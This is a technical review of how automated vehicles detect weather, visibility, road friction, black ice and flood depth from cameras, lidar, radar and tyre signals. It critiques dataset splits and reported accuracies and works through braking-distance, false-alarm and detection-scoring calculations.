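The effects that weaken a vehicle's sensors also give clues to the weather. Fog washes out the distant parts of a camera image, snowflakes leave isolated points in a lidar scan, and raindrops collect on sensor windows. Software can turn these clues into a label, such as "fog", or a measurement, such as a visibility of 120 metres. A vehicle needs this information because a camera-based detector may not be able to tell an empty road from one hidden by fog, as Wymenga points out in *Weather Condition Estimation in Automated Vehicles* (2018).

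### Weather labels from a camera

In older methods, engineers choose which properties of an image to measure. Wymenga uses seven, including noise, edge strength and local contrast. Another is the dark channel, which is the lowest red, green or blue value in a small patch. Clear images nearly always contain some very dark pixels, and fog lightens them. The software calculates these properties for the whole image and for 12 rectangles within it, because the top middle usually shows sky and the bottom middle usually shows road. A classifier then learns which values go with which weather.

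Newer networks learn the useful properties themselves. Introvigne, Ramazzina and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Environment Condition Classification for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one called RECNet, which works in three steps:

1. An image network turns a single colour frame into a map of visual features.
2. Six small classifiers read the same map. They cover time of day, precipitation, fog, road, roadside and type of surroundings.
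3. Each classifier chooses its own class, so the output can be "fog" and "light rain" at once.

The data are 12,997 frames from DENSE, a dataset recorded over more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. RECNet processes 20 frames a second on one graphics processor. Its accuracy is 99% for time of day, 93% for fog, 92% for surroundings, 89% for precipitation, 85% for the roadside and 84% for the road. (The paper gives an overall accuracy of 92%, but these six figures average 90%.)

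The paper does not explain how the team divided the frames between training and testing, so the test frames may show new roads or only other moments from the drives used in training. Frames from the same drives would be much easier to classify, because a network can learn to associate a particular street with the weather on the day of recording.

Better labels account for much of the reported improvement. The network reached 80% with DENSE's original labels, 90% after relabelling and 92% with the new classes. The original labels allowed only one kind of weather per frame, and one surface condition for the road and pavement together. Relabelling presumably changed the test labels as well as the training labels, so the gain does not measure how much better the network became at recognising weather.

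### Several attributes at once

*Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed classification, with 12 attributes and 53 classes. The attributes include the type and intensity of the weather, visibility, glare, road spray, and water or snow on the windscreen. The method is based on the idea that weather, like a painter's style, alters colour, contrast and texture across a whole image.

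The larger of the two main models keeps only the early and middle layers of a standard image network, which respond more to texture than to whole objects. For each attribute, an attention step gives more weight to the most useful parts of the image, such as the sky for cloud cover. A separate classifier then assigns the class.

The smaller model divides the image into patches and calculates a Gram matrix for each, *G* = *XX*ᵀ/*A*. Each row of *X* contains the strength of one visual feature at each of the patch's *A* positions. The matrix therefore records which features occur together in the patch, but not exactly where. This model has about 2.4 million parameters and processes 25 frames a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer.

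The dataset has 503,875 images from 227 public videos, each labelled by majority vote among three people. The models were trained on 250,000 images and tested on 25,000. The larger model has an average F1 score of 0.990, and the smaller one 0.985. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

These scores are hard to interpret because all 227 videos supplied both training and test images. Training images from the same video are on average 63 frames apart, or about two seconds at 30 frames a second. Most test images therefore probably have a nearly identical image in the training set.

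Tests on three outside datasets are more informative, although they cover only the type of weather. Without retraining, the larger model's F1 was 0.81 on Image2Weather, 0.90 on MWI and 0.98 on a Kaggle dataset. Some of the drop in F1 may come from errors in the outside labels. Introvigne and colleagues point out that Image2Weather takes its labels from a weather website, matched by time and place, so a label may not match the weather in the photograph. The other 11 attributes, including visibility and spray, have not been tested on outside data.

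Ouattara and colleagues also warn that people disagree about where "medium" intensity ends and "high" begins. The team is now collecting road-camera images alongside measurements from nearby weather stations, which would let a model learn to estimate rainfall in mm/h and visibility in metres.

### Droplets and flakes in lidar data

A lidar point on a car usually has several neighbours on the same car, while a point on a snowflake often has none. Introvigne and colleagues used this difference to label precipitation intensity, which people found hard to judge from images. For every point, their software counts the neighbours within a radius of

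*r* = 3 × *a* × π*R*/180

where *a* is the lidar's horizontal resolution in degrees and *R* is the distance to the point. At a resolution of 0.2°, the radius is 21 centimetres at 20 metres and 42 centimetres at 40 metres. It grows with distance because the laser beams spread out. A point with fewer than three neighbours counts as clutter, and if clutter makes up more than 8% of the scan, the software labels the precipitation heavy.

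The team set the 8% threshold in a weather chamber with artificial rain, then applied it to snow after checking examples by eye. *DSOR* (2021), which presents another snow filter, finds that this neighbour count misses some flakes in heavy snowfall. Spray can also produce isolated points, so the count alone does not show that it is raining.

Other methods learn from statistics of the whole scan. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) describes an earlier classifier that sorts scans into clear, fog and rain, and extends it to estimate the rainfall rate. Chamber tests suggest that this is feasible. In *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019), the number of points on droplets varied with visibility in fog (10 to 100 metres) and with the rainfall rate in rain (15 to 55 mm/h). The total number of points stayed the same because false points replaced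 real ones.

The pattern is less regular on real roads, as averages from the driving dataset *MUSES* (2024) show. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Weather | Points per scan | Share beyond 40 m | Points beyond 40 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 62,862 | 12.66% | About 7,960 |
| Fog | 41,377 | 3.28% | About 1,360 |
| Rain | 53,563 | 14.25% | About 7,630 |
| Snow | 63,713 | 8.59% | About 5,470 |

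Fog removed a third of all points and five sixths of the distant ones. This loss probably didn't show up in the chamber because its surfaces are close enough for nearly every pulse to return something. Snow scans have slightly more points than clear ones, so simply counting points would not detect snow. Rain hardly changes the number of distant points. The streets also differ between the weather groups, and a narrow street has fewer distant surfaces in any weather.

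Radar clutter, which reached farther in heavier rain in the tests by Sezgin and colleagues, could help to measure rain but not fog.

### When one image fits several kinds of weather

Different weather can produce nearly the same image. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (Halin, Piérard and colleagues, 2024) shows two almost identical images from the CARLA simulator, made with very different weather settings. A third image, made with the average of those settings, looks quite different. A network that estimates the average of the possible settings can therefore output weather settings that could not have produced the image.

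One method estimates a probability for each combination of six settings: cloud, fog, precipitation, water on the ground, wind and the height of the sun. It uses a normalising flow, a network that learns to reshape a simple bell curve into a more complicated distribution. For an ambiguous image, the distribution can have two peaks, such as one for light fog under heavy cloud and another for denser fog under a brighter sky.

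All the images come from CARLA, with 500,000 for training, 100,000 for validation and 35,000 for testing. The team varied the virtual towns and chose the weather at random for each image, but does not mention reserving any town for testing. Training and test images may therefore show the same streets, although recognising a street would not help a model predict the weather in this dataset.

The team fed weather sampled from the predictions back into the simulator, and most of the resulting images looked very similar to the original. However, all nine versions of the model were overconfident: their predicted ranges contained the true weather less often than they should have. The best calibrated version was trained on only 50,000 images.

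Halin and colleagues also tested whether a set of images came from outside an operational design domain (ODD). They averaged the distributions over the set and checked whether a mixture of three permitted kinds of weather could reproduce the average. Over 330 simulated runs, the mismatch was an effective sign that the set included weather outside the ODD. A real vehicle would need a different scale, because the CARLA simulator expresses fog density as a percentage, while an ODD limit is usually in metres.

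### Measuring visibility

A camera can estimate visibility from how quickly contrast fades with distance. Suppose two identical dark posts stand in front of a pale barrier, 25 and 50 metres from the camera. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the nearer post differs from the barrier by 0.19 in the camera's image, and the farther one by 0.09.

1. The ratio of the two differences is 2.11, and its natural logarithm is 0.75.
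2. Dividing by the 25 metres between the posts gives an extinction coefficient of 0.03 per metre.
3. Dividing 3 by this coefficient gives a meteorological optical range of 100 metres.

The calculation needs similar objects at known distances under even light, which few streets provide. A trained network can use scenes that don't meet these conditions, but its training requires measured visibility. Slides written before the winter of 2018–19 and published by SIRWEC (2022), the international road-weather commission, describe an early example. The network divided visibility into three bands on a percentage scale, and its developers had tested it only in snow.

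Waymo measures fog with its robotaxi fleet. Its post *A fog blog* (2021) describes test cars with extra instruments that measure droplet density. It calls an optical range of 500 metres "very foggy", while a scene at 1,300 metres does not look foggy at all. *What's in the forecast* (2022) reports that Waymo then combined data from the vehicles' normal sensors with readings from dedicated visibility sensors to produce its own visibility measure. The vehicles also use raindrops on their sensor windows to classify the weather.

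Combining these measurements across the fleet maps fog as it moves in from the Pacific and clears later in the morning. Ordinary weather stations are too sparse for this, and many are at airports. One station near San Francisco is on a mountain at about 1,080 metres, above most of the local cloud. Waymo reports that the fleet also detects drizzle that the local weather radar misses. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) still describes each vehicle as a mobile weather station that shares data with the others in its city. None of the three accounts gives the error of the visibility measure in metres, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would work for enforcing an ODD limit.

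ROADVIEW, the European harsh-weather project, has developed a method that estimates visibility range and weather conditions during the drive from camera, lidar and radar data. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists the project report on this method, *Environmental and weather condition state estimates*, under *Robust Automated Driving in Extreme Weather*. Slides by Tarkiainen (2025), in *Robust Automated Driving in Extreme Weather*, show the visibility estimate going to a module that limits the vehicle's speed. The slides give test errors for the project's grip estimator but none for visibility.

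The project had facilities suitable for measuring that error. CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* (2026) describes a test hall that can produce fog with a visibility of about seven metres and rain of up to 120 mm/h. Its account of the final event in August 2026 lists visibility detection among the results but again gives no error figure.

### Wet roads, dirty lenses and darkness

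A wet road can look like falling rain because both produce reflections and blurred lights. Drops on the windscreen don't prove that it is raining, since they may be spray from the lorry ahead. Isolated lidar points all around the car suggest rain, while a trail of them behind each vehicle suggests spray. Mistaking a wet road for rain matters because an ODD may allow wet roads but not rain. The road surface itself is harder to judge. Road condition has the lowest accuracy in RECNet, and ground condition has the lowest F1 in both of the main models by Ouattara and colleagues.

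A greasy or misted lens can look like fog because both reduce contrast. Fog reduces it more for distant objects than for near ones, but an even film reduces it by the same proportion for both. If a film halves the two brightness differences in the post example, their ratio is still 2.11 and the calculated visibility is still 100 metres. A method that judges overall contrast would report thicker fog. A patch of dirt stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves, and a second camera is unlikely to have the same patch.

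Optical range describes the air, so it may be many kilometres on a clear night. The camera may still detect nothing beyond the headlamps because few objects are bright enough to see, and this can look like poor visibility. Distant street lamps that remain sharp suggest clear air, as do normal lidar returns from far away. Ouattara and colleagues therefore give light and visibility separate labels. A vehicle that mistook darkness for fog would slow down or stop needlessly. It could also miss real fog if it attributed every poor image to darkness.

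### False alarms and delay

Even a very accurate classifier gives many false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose fog is present in 1% of frames, and a classifier detects 99% of foggy frames and correctly clears 99% of the others. In 10,000 frames, the results are:

| | Fog alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fog | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Half of the 198 alarms are false. If fog were present in only 0.1% of frames, 91% of the alarms would be false. If it were present in 20%, as it might be in a dataset that deliberately includes bad weather, only 4% would be false. A test set with plenty of fog therefore makes alarms look much more reliable than they would be on the road. If both 99% figures were 93% instead, 88% of alarms would be false at a fog rate of 1%.

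Outside information can change these odds. If another vehicle has just reported fog on the same street, the chance of fog there may rise from 1% to 30%. With the same 99% classifier, only about 2% of alarms would then be false. This is a good reason to combine a fleet map with on-board classification, if the map is recent.

Smoothing over time also reduces false alarms. At 20 frames a second, the 99% classifier gives about 720 false results in an hour of clear driving. If the software raises an alarm only after three foggy results in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one in 14 hours. The rule delays a true alarm by only two frames, or a tenth of a second.

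Real errors are seldom independent. A reflection that causes misclassifications for two seconds produces 40 wrong results in a row, which satisfies the three-frame rule. The software could instead require 54 foggy results out of the 60 from the last three seconds. Requiring all 60 would be too strict, because even in steady fog the classifier would produce 60 foggy results in a row only 55% of the time. The 54-frame rule filters out the reflection but delays a true alarm by about 2.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels 75 metres in that time, which is farther than it could see in fog with an optical range of 50 metres.

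Giving the network several frames at once does not easily solve this problem. Introvigne and colleagues tried five successive frames as input, and the single-frame version did better.

### Correct labels and blind sensors

Recognising the weather does not replace degradation detection, which means a system detecting that its own sensors or perception have become worse. A classifier can correctly label the weather as snow while slush covers the lidar's window, or as clear while low sun blinds the front camera. According to CCAM, ROADVIEW's central question is how a vehicle can assess the reliability of its sensor information as the weather changes.

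One approach measures the quality of the sensor data directly. According to CORDIS, ROADVIEW uses "data readiness levels" to indicate where camera images are blurred, distorted or badly exposed, and where lidar and radar data contain noise. The project began with 43 quality tools for images and five for point clouds. Such measures can detect a misted lens without identifying whether the cause is fog, breath or grease. They can also mislead, because a clean camera facing a plain concrete wall records few edges, and distribution shift can cause a detector to fail even when the image is sharp.

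A vehicle can also check its sensors against objects on its map. If the map places a road sign 80 metres ahead, a working lidar should return points from it. A lorry may be hiding one missing sign, but five missing in a row suggest that the lidar has lost range. This check gives the most useful result for a planner, which can set a safe speed much more precisely from a lidar range of 45 metres than from the label "fog". It works poorly on roads with few mapped objects.

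A vehicle can check its sensors against each other without a map. If the radar tracks a car that the camera repeatedly misses, the camera's range has probably dropped, although the radar may be tracking a false reflection. The comparison fails when slush covers both sensors, because both then miss the car. A network's confidence in its own output is also weak evidence, because every model Halin and colleagues tested was overconfident, even on simulated images like those it had trained on.

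After detecting a loss of sensor performance, the vehicle has to find the cause. *ROADVIEW* (2023), from the Swedish road research institute VTI, describes distinguishing weather effects from sensor defects as one of the project's tasks. Washing or heating a dirty sensor may restore it within seconds, so a vehicle can clean the sensor's window and compare the data before and after. If the data stay poor under a clear sky and the other sensors work normally, the sensor probably needs repair.

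## How a vehicle judges grip and standing water

Even with clean sensors and a correct weather label, a vehicle may not know how quickly it can stop. On a level road, the shortest braking distance is

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

- *v* is the speed in metres per second when the brakes take hold.
- *μ* is the friction coefficient between the tyres and the road.
- *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².

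The tyres can slow the car at a rate of at most *μg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *g* is gravitational acceleration, so the shortest braking distance from speed *v* is *v*²/(2*μg*). From 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), this is about 12 metres on dry asphalt, 49 metres on packed snow and 98 metres on ice, using roughly typical coefficients of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The car also travels 14 metres for every second before the brakes take hold.

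An error in the friction coefficient matters most on a slippery road. A car that assumes 0.8 when the true value is 0.7 stops less than 2 metres beyond the predicted point, but one that assumes 0.2 when the true value is 0.1 stops 49 metres beyond it.

### One surface class, many friction coefficients

A label such as "snow" gives only a range of friction coefficients. Grip also depends on the tyre's rubber, tread and pressure, the temperature (ice is usually most slippery near its melting point) and the depth of any water. If "snow" covers coefficients from 0.15 to 0.35, the braking distance from 50 km/h could be 28 to 66 metres.

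Stopping distance depends on the type of paving as well as on how wet it is. *RoadSaW* (Cordes, Reinders and colleagues, 2022) cites 21.37 metres from 50 km/h on dry asphalt and 33.30 metres on wet cobblestones.

Some research converts road-surface classes into friction coefficients with a lookup table. *Improved MobileNet V3-Based Identification Method for Road Adhesion Coefficient* uses 4,000 road images in four classes and assigns each class the median value from a published reference table. Because the network identifies only the surface, a car with worn summer tyres would get the same coefficient as one with new winter tyres.

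### Ahead of the car and at the tyre

A vehicle can sense the road ahead or measure what happens where its tyres touch the ground. Sensing the road ahead gives the vehicle time to respond but shows only the surface, while measuring at the tyres gives direct evidence of grip, but only for road the vehicle has already reached.

Even a short warning of ice is useful. Suppose a car on dry asphalt detects ice 30 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, it can stop before the ice if the brakes take hold within about 1.2 seconds. At 80 km/h, braking alone takes 31 metres, so the car can slow down but not stop in time.

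Infrared sensors give the best non-contact measurements of water and ice on the road. Water and ice absorb infrared wavelengths in slightly different patterns, so a sensor can distinguish them and estimate the thickness of a water film by comparing the light that returns at several wavelengths. One such sensor, MARWIS, resolves differences of a thousandth of a millimetre. Cordes and colleagues mounted it on the front of a truck, one metre above the road. They consider it too large and expensive for production vehicles, so its main use in this research is to check other methods.

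### Camera classifiers and their datasets

Many vehicles already have a front camera, and most recent work on assessing the road surface ahead trains networks on images from it. Zhao and Wei (2022), in *A road surface image dataset with detailed annotations for driving assistance applications*, present one of the largest collections, RSCD. They drove around Beijing in daylight with a camera on a car's bonnet, which took five pictures a second and had a view of up to 20 metres. They then cut out patches of road and sorted 370,151 of them by eye.

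RSCD labels six surface states: dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow and ice. It combines these with four materials and three degrees of unevenness, but some combinations have no separate label, so there are 27 classes. A later version has about a million images.

In *RoadFormer*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) used the larger version to train a network that combines fine texture with patterns across the whole patch. Its accuracy was 92.52% on the 27 classes, but its average recall, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, was only 83.34%. After the team merged the classes into dry, wet, water, snow and ice, accuracy rose to 96.50%. The most prominent confusions were dry with wet and wet with water, which the team attributes partly to subjective labels.

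At 50 km/h, RSCD's camera moves less than 3 metres between pictures, so near-identical training and test images may inflate the scores, as they may for the weather classifiers. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (Sutter, Sulia and colleagues, 2025), a study of roadside cameras in New York State, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The researchers labelled images from 45 of the state's roughly 2,400 cameras. Their image network scored 80.8% when the training and validation sets shared cameras, but 69.1% on cameras absent from the training set.

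Weather data recovered most of that loss. Adding six values from a weather forecast, including temperature, humidity and new snow, raised test accuracy on unseen cameras from 68.1% to 80.2%. Combining five models brought it to 81.5%. The final system recognised 90.1% of dry roads but only 75.9% of wet ones. An on-board classifier could use a forecast in the same way, although these results come from fixed cameras with a different view of the road.

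The labels in RoadSaW, the dataset by Cordes and colleagues, come from measurements. The team used sprinklers to wet asphalt, concrete and cobblestones on a test track, drove a truck over them, and matched each image patch to a MARWIS reading of the water film. The dataset has four degrees of wetness for each material, or two in a simpler version.

| Dataset | Size | Classes | Source of labels | Split | Result |
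| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSCD, larger version | About 1 million patches | 27, or 5 after merging | Appearance, judged by people | About 960,000 training, 20,000 validation and 50,000 test images | Accuracy 92.52%, or 96.50% with 5 classes |
| New York cameras | 21,653 images | Severe snow, snow, wet, dry, poor visibility, obstructed | Appearance, judged by people with help from weather observations | Six parts, with each camera in only one | Accuracy 81.5% on the five weather-related classes |
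| RoadSaW | About 720,000 patches | 12, or 6 in the simpler version | Measured water film and known paving | About 70% training, 20% validation, 10% test, with sequences kept whole | F1 64.24%, or 91.58% with 6 classes, at 7.5 m |

RoadSaW's scores fall with distance. At 30 metres, F1 is 58.27% with 12 classes and 80.32% with 6. A change of vehicle or season is a larger problem. On recordings from the same truck in another season, a second model scored 88.28% with 6 classes but only 20.93% with 12. On a car with a lower camera, in another season and with drops and wipers on the windscreen, it scored 51.18% with 6 classes and 0.78% with 12, where guessing among equally common classes would give about 8%. A manufacturer would therefore need training data from its own camera positions.

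The class names can also mislead. RoadSaW labels asphalt "very wet" once the water film reaches 0.05 mm, but DATEX II would class the same film as only `moist`.

None of these three datasets measured friction. Some smaller efforts have used instrument readings. *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) describes earlier work that trained networks on readings from two measuring wheels in contact with the road. *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (2024) matched images from 58 Finnish roadside cameras with readings from optical friction sensors. These sensors do not touch the road, so their friction values are estimates.

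### Tyre noise

Tyres sound different on a wet road because they squeeze out water and throw it up behind them. *Detecting Road Surface Wetness from Audio* (2015) is an early application of deep learning to this sound. A more recent system, cited by Ouattara and colleagues, converted on-board recordings into charts of loudness by pitch and time. It classified road surfaces, including slippery ones, with up to 98% accuracy.

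A microphone that records tyre noise works in the dark and does not need a clear view of the road. But the noise varies with speed, tyres and paving as well as water, and it gives no information about the road ahead. A noisy wet road can still have good grip, so tyre noise is better evidence of water than of friction.

### Why gentle driving reveals little about grip

To pass a braking or driving force to the road, a tyre has to slip slightly. Longitudinal slip is the difference between the wheel's rolling speed and the car's speed, divided by the car's speed:

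*κ* = (*rω* − *v*) / *v*

Here *r* is the tyre's rolling radius and *ω* is the wheel's rotation rate in radians per second. As slip increases from zero, the force first rises almost in proportion, then levels off at a peak, which sets the friction coefficient. The force usually falls if the wheel slips more.

In ordinary driving, the tyres stay far below this peak. A car that slows gently at 0.5 m/s² uses a friction coefficient of about 0.05. This shows that at least 0.05 is available, but glare ice and dry asphalt both provide at least that much. Only a manoeuvre near the limit, such as hard braking, reveals the maximum.

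Some methods try to infer maximum grip from the first, nearly straight part of the curve, whose slope can vary with the surface. Ojala (2026) warns in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that these estimates are noisy and that the slope may not match grip on every surface. Tyre temperature, wear and pressure can also change the slope. The signal is also tiny. At 50 km/h, a slip of 0.2% is a speed difference of about 0.03 m/s, less than a third of the 0.1 m/s random speed error in Ojala's simulated satellite receiver.

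Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, tested whether machine learning could find other clues to the road surface during cruising. They recorded about 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice with an electric car on winter tyres. They used two classes, "grip" for dry or damp surfaces and "slip" for snow or ice. The surface labels came from an optical sensor, so this study did not measure friction either.

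One model uses four statistics from each four-second window, based on acceleration, slip and the relative speeds of the front and rear wheels. It recognised 98% of the grip windows and 92% of the slip windows. A neural network that uses 13 signals directly from two-second windows recognised 98.85% of the grip windows and 89.03% of the slip windows. Both run in under a tenth of a second on a Raspberry Pi, but smoothing the output adds a delay of about three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres.

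The team split its 4-second windows of data 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets. A new window starts every tenth of a second, so a test window can share 3.9 seconds of data with a training window. The team points out this overlap but gives no error rates for its tests on separate drives. The study also excluded wet roads, slush and changes of surface, which makes the task much easier.

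The reported precision of 97.9% for slip warnings applies to a test set with about equal numbers of both classes. If snow or ice covered 1% of a car's route, only about 32% of the model's warnings would be correct.

Ojala takes a different approach and maps friction after the drive. The method, FrictionMap, works in three steps:

1. It estimates the car's motion and tyre forces from the whole recording, so later measurements can correct earlier estimates.
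2. It keeps only moments when slip exceeds 0.15, then takes the five highest friction values in each 20-metre stretch.
3. It fits a smooth curve through these values to estimate friction along the route, with a margin of uncertainty.

FrictionMap's average error was 0.050, compared with 0.103 for the best method that estimates friction during the drive. At a true coefficient of 0.2, an overestimate of 0.05 would give a predicted braking distance of 39 metres from 50 km/h, when the actual distance would be 49 metres. The errors were measured in a simulation on level ground in which the car deliberately accelerated, braked and steered hard. Ojala expects FrictionMap to do worse in natural driving, which has fewer moments of high slip. A robotaxi that drives smoothly for its passengers would have few such moments.

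### Black ice

Black ice is a layer of ice so thin and clear that the road shows through it. In a camera image, it can look almost the same as wet asphalt. The braking distance from 50 km/h is about 20 metres on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, and about 98 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1.

The main datasets give little evidence that classifiers can recognise black ice. RSCD has an "ice" class, but people assigned the labels by eye and could easily mistake clear ice for water. A network trained on those labels would learn the same mistake. The New York study has no ice class, and RoadSaW covers only dry and wet surfaces. The cruising study combines ice with snow, so its scores do not show how well its classifier recognises ice alone.

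Surface temperature can help distinguish water from ice when a camera cannot. A road that looks wet at +6 °C is almost certainly wet, while one at −2 °C may be icy if nobody has salted it. Most cars measure only air temperature, and the road can be colder than the air, especially on a bridge. A cautious system would therefore treat a shiny surface near freezing as possible ice until it had better evidence. An infrared sensor could provide that evidence, but if it measures a spot just ahead of the wheels, the car has almost no time to brake.

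### Patchy snow

Patchy snow is usually easy to see, but a single label cannot describe it because one view of the road may include bare asphalt, slush and packed snow. *Camera-Based Road Snow Coverage Estimation* (Cordes and Broszio, 2023) adds three snow classes to RoadSaW's 12. VISCODA, which publishes the dataset, lists them as fresh fallen, fully packed and partially covered snow.

Each snow image covers 12.96 square metres, or 3.6 metres on each side if the patch is square. That is wider than a car, so the label "partially covered" does not show which wheels will be on snow. This matters because a car with its left wheels on asphalt and right wheels on ice tends to turn left when it brakes. To predict this, software needs a separate surface estimate for each wheel's path.

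On a fully snow-covered road, the tracks of earlier vehicles may be the best place to drive. In *Tracking the Invisible*, Yang and Bos (2026) expect these tracks to offer better traction and more predictable handling. Their network is trained to find the tracks in combined colour and thermal camera images. To create the training labels, software uses satellite positioning to mark in each image where the recording vehicle's wheels went next. This avoids manual labelling, but the labels show only where the vehicle drove, not how much grip it had. Traffic can also polish packed snow in the tracks until it is icy.

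Finding the road under snow is a separate task from judging grip. Toikka, Alamikkotervo and Ojala (2025), in *Label Correction for Road Segmentation Using Road-side Cameras*, used images from 927 Finnish roadside cameras. They marked the road once per camera and transferred the outline to later images, correcting for small camera movements. The best resulting model marked the road area very accurately in 800 winter images taken from a car, but it does not estimate friction.

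### Standing water

Water reduces grip most when a tyre cannot push it aside quickly enough. The tyre then rides up on the water and loses much of its contact with the road, which is called aquaplaning. The risk rises with speed, water depth and tread wear, so no single friction coefficient applies to a puddle. Deeper water can also stop or damage a vehicle, even at walking pace.

A vehicle first has to detect the water. *FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) presents about 5,340 sets of camera, lidar and position data that a test car recorded at five places around Brisbane, mostly after a major flood in 2025. Much of the water returned no lidar signal. A gap in the lidar points may therefore indicate water, but the gap doesn't show how deep the water is.

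The team tested five models that detect water in camera images. It scored each by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true water areas by the total area the two cover. A model trained at one site scored 86.88% there but 6.93 to 31.06% at the other four. None of the models scored above 44% at a site it had not trained on. They often missed water farther away, which could lead a car to drive into a flood. They also mistook shadows and uneven paving for water, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

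### Why depth is hard to infer

The depth of water is harder to determine than its presence because a deep flood can have the same surface appearance as a shallow puddle. A camera 1.26 metres above the road views water 30 metres ahead at an angle of about 2.4° to the surface. At that angle, still water reflects about three quarters of the light, so the image of the water shows mostly reflected sky and buildings. Closer to the car, more light comes from below the surface, but mud often hides the bottom.

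People often judge water depth from partly submerged objects. *Automated urban waterlogging assessment and early warning* (2025) gives the example of water halfway up the tyres of nearby vehicles. This indicates a depth only if the tyre size is known. Fuad and Qian (2026), in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, list tyre heights of 63 cm for a saloon car and 94 cm for a bus, so halfway up is about 32 cm on the car and 47 cm on the bus.

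Fuad and Qian trained a model that combines vision and language to estimate water depths from 0 to 40 cm. They included the vehicle's tyre height and ground clearance with each training image, since pixels alone do not determine the depth. The average error was below 1 cm, but the training images came from a game engine, because real photographs with precise depth labels are scarce. The earlier methods they review had average errors of about 8 to 25 cm on flood images. Such errors are large for an electric car, whose battery may be at risk in water 15 to 25 cm deep.

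Comparing the waterline with a vehicle standing in the water shows the depth only at that spot. The road may dip farther on, and an empty flooded road may have nothing to compare the waterline with.

### Maps, roadside sensors and other vehicles

A map of the dry road's height can help a car estimate the depth of standing water. Suppose the car finds the edge of still water where the map gives a road height of 12.40 metres, and the lowest point ahead is at 12.05 metres. The water at that lowest point should be about 35 cm deep. If the car misplaces the edge by 2 metres on a 4% slope, the estimate is off by 8 cm. The method can fail badly if the water is flowing or has washed away part of the road.

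The car also has to locate itself on the map, and flooding makes this harder to do with cameras. Malone and colleagues tested eight methods that recognise a place by comparing images. All eight were correct every time on dry roads. On flooded roads, their average scores fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, and by 18 for the weakest method. Satellite positioning can reduce this problem where reception is good.

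Fixed sensors avoid some of these difficulties because their surroundings stay the same. *Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (2026) discusses surveillance cameras that estimate water levels from landmarks, and finds little work on real-time flood detection aboard vehicles. A depth gauge in an underpass can also measure the water before a car arrives. For wet pavement, *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) describes embedded sensors and weather stations as accurate but sparse and expensive to maintain.

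Other vehicles can cover the roads between these sensors. A car whose wheels slip on a bend can share the location and its friction estimate, which warns the next car before its own tyres reach the bend. The estimate depends on the first car's tyres, so a value measured with winter tyres may be too high for a car on summer ones. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence about grip than a report of slipping, because a hundred cars can drive gently over ice without any reaching the limit of grip.

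## How much learned perception loses in bad weather, and what recovers it

Learned perception usually detects cars and people less well in bad weather. The measured loss ranges from a few percent to half the score, and in some tests, scores were better in fog or heavy snow than in clear air. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tests in streets, sensors and scoring.

### How researchers score a detector

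A 3D object detector draws a box around each object it finds. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well this box matches the true one. It is the space the two boxes share, divided by the total space they cover. Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the detector's box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward. Seen from above, the boxes share 6 square metres and cover 10 in total, so the IoU is 0.6. The box counts as a correct detection if the threshold is 0.5, but if the threshold is 0.7, it counts as a false alarm and the car counts as missed.

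The detector also gives each box a confidence value. If the software accepts only the most confident boxes, nearly all of them are correct (high precision), but it misses many objects (low recall). If it also accepts doubtful boxes, it finds more objects but usually raises more false alarms. Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100, so an AP of 64 does not mean that the detector finds 64% of the cars.

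AP values from different tests are not comparable. *RAF* reports that one detector, on the same recordings, had an AP of 82.0 when the boxes were compared from above and 57.4 when they were compared in three dimensions.

### Datasets recorded in bad weather

Labelled recordings of real bad weather are scarce. In *How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) compare the snow datasets with KITTI, a clear-weather dataset that researchers regard as about the minimum for training a modern detector. The clear-weather and snow subsets of Seeing Through Fog, also called DENSE, each have fewer labelled frames than KITTI. The team's own dataset, CADC+, adds clear-weather drives to CADC, a Canadian dataset that contains only drives in snow.

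Three newer datasets appeared in 2026. Yang and Bos (*Beyond the Snowflakes*, 2026) created WADS-3D by drawing boxes around the cars in WADS, a collection of lidar scans from severe snow in northern Michigan. Aksoy announced Snowy Scenes, which comes from real winter drives in Finland, in *Release of Snowy Scenes*. *Fog-FWL* (2026) contains lidar recordings from artificial fog.

| Dataset | Sensors | Size | Labels | Weather and its severity |
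| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing Through Fog (DENSE) | Colour, near-infrared and thermal cameras, lidar, radar | About 6,200 clear and 4,700 snowy frames, plus fog and rain | 2D and 3D boxes | Fog, rain, and lighter snow than in CADC |
| CADC | Cameras, 32-channel lidar | 7,000 frames in 74 sequences | 3D boxes | Snow, with flakes making up 0.7 to 21% of lidar points |
| CADC+ | Same as CADC | Adds 75 clear sequences | 3D boxes, on every tenth training frame | Clear winter weather to pair with CADC |
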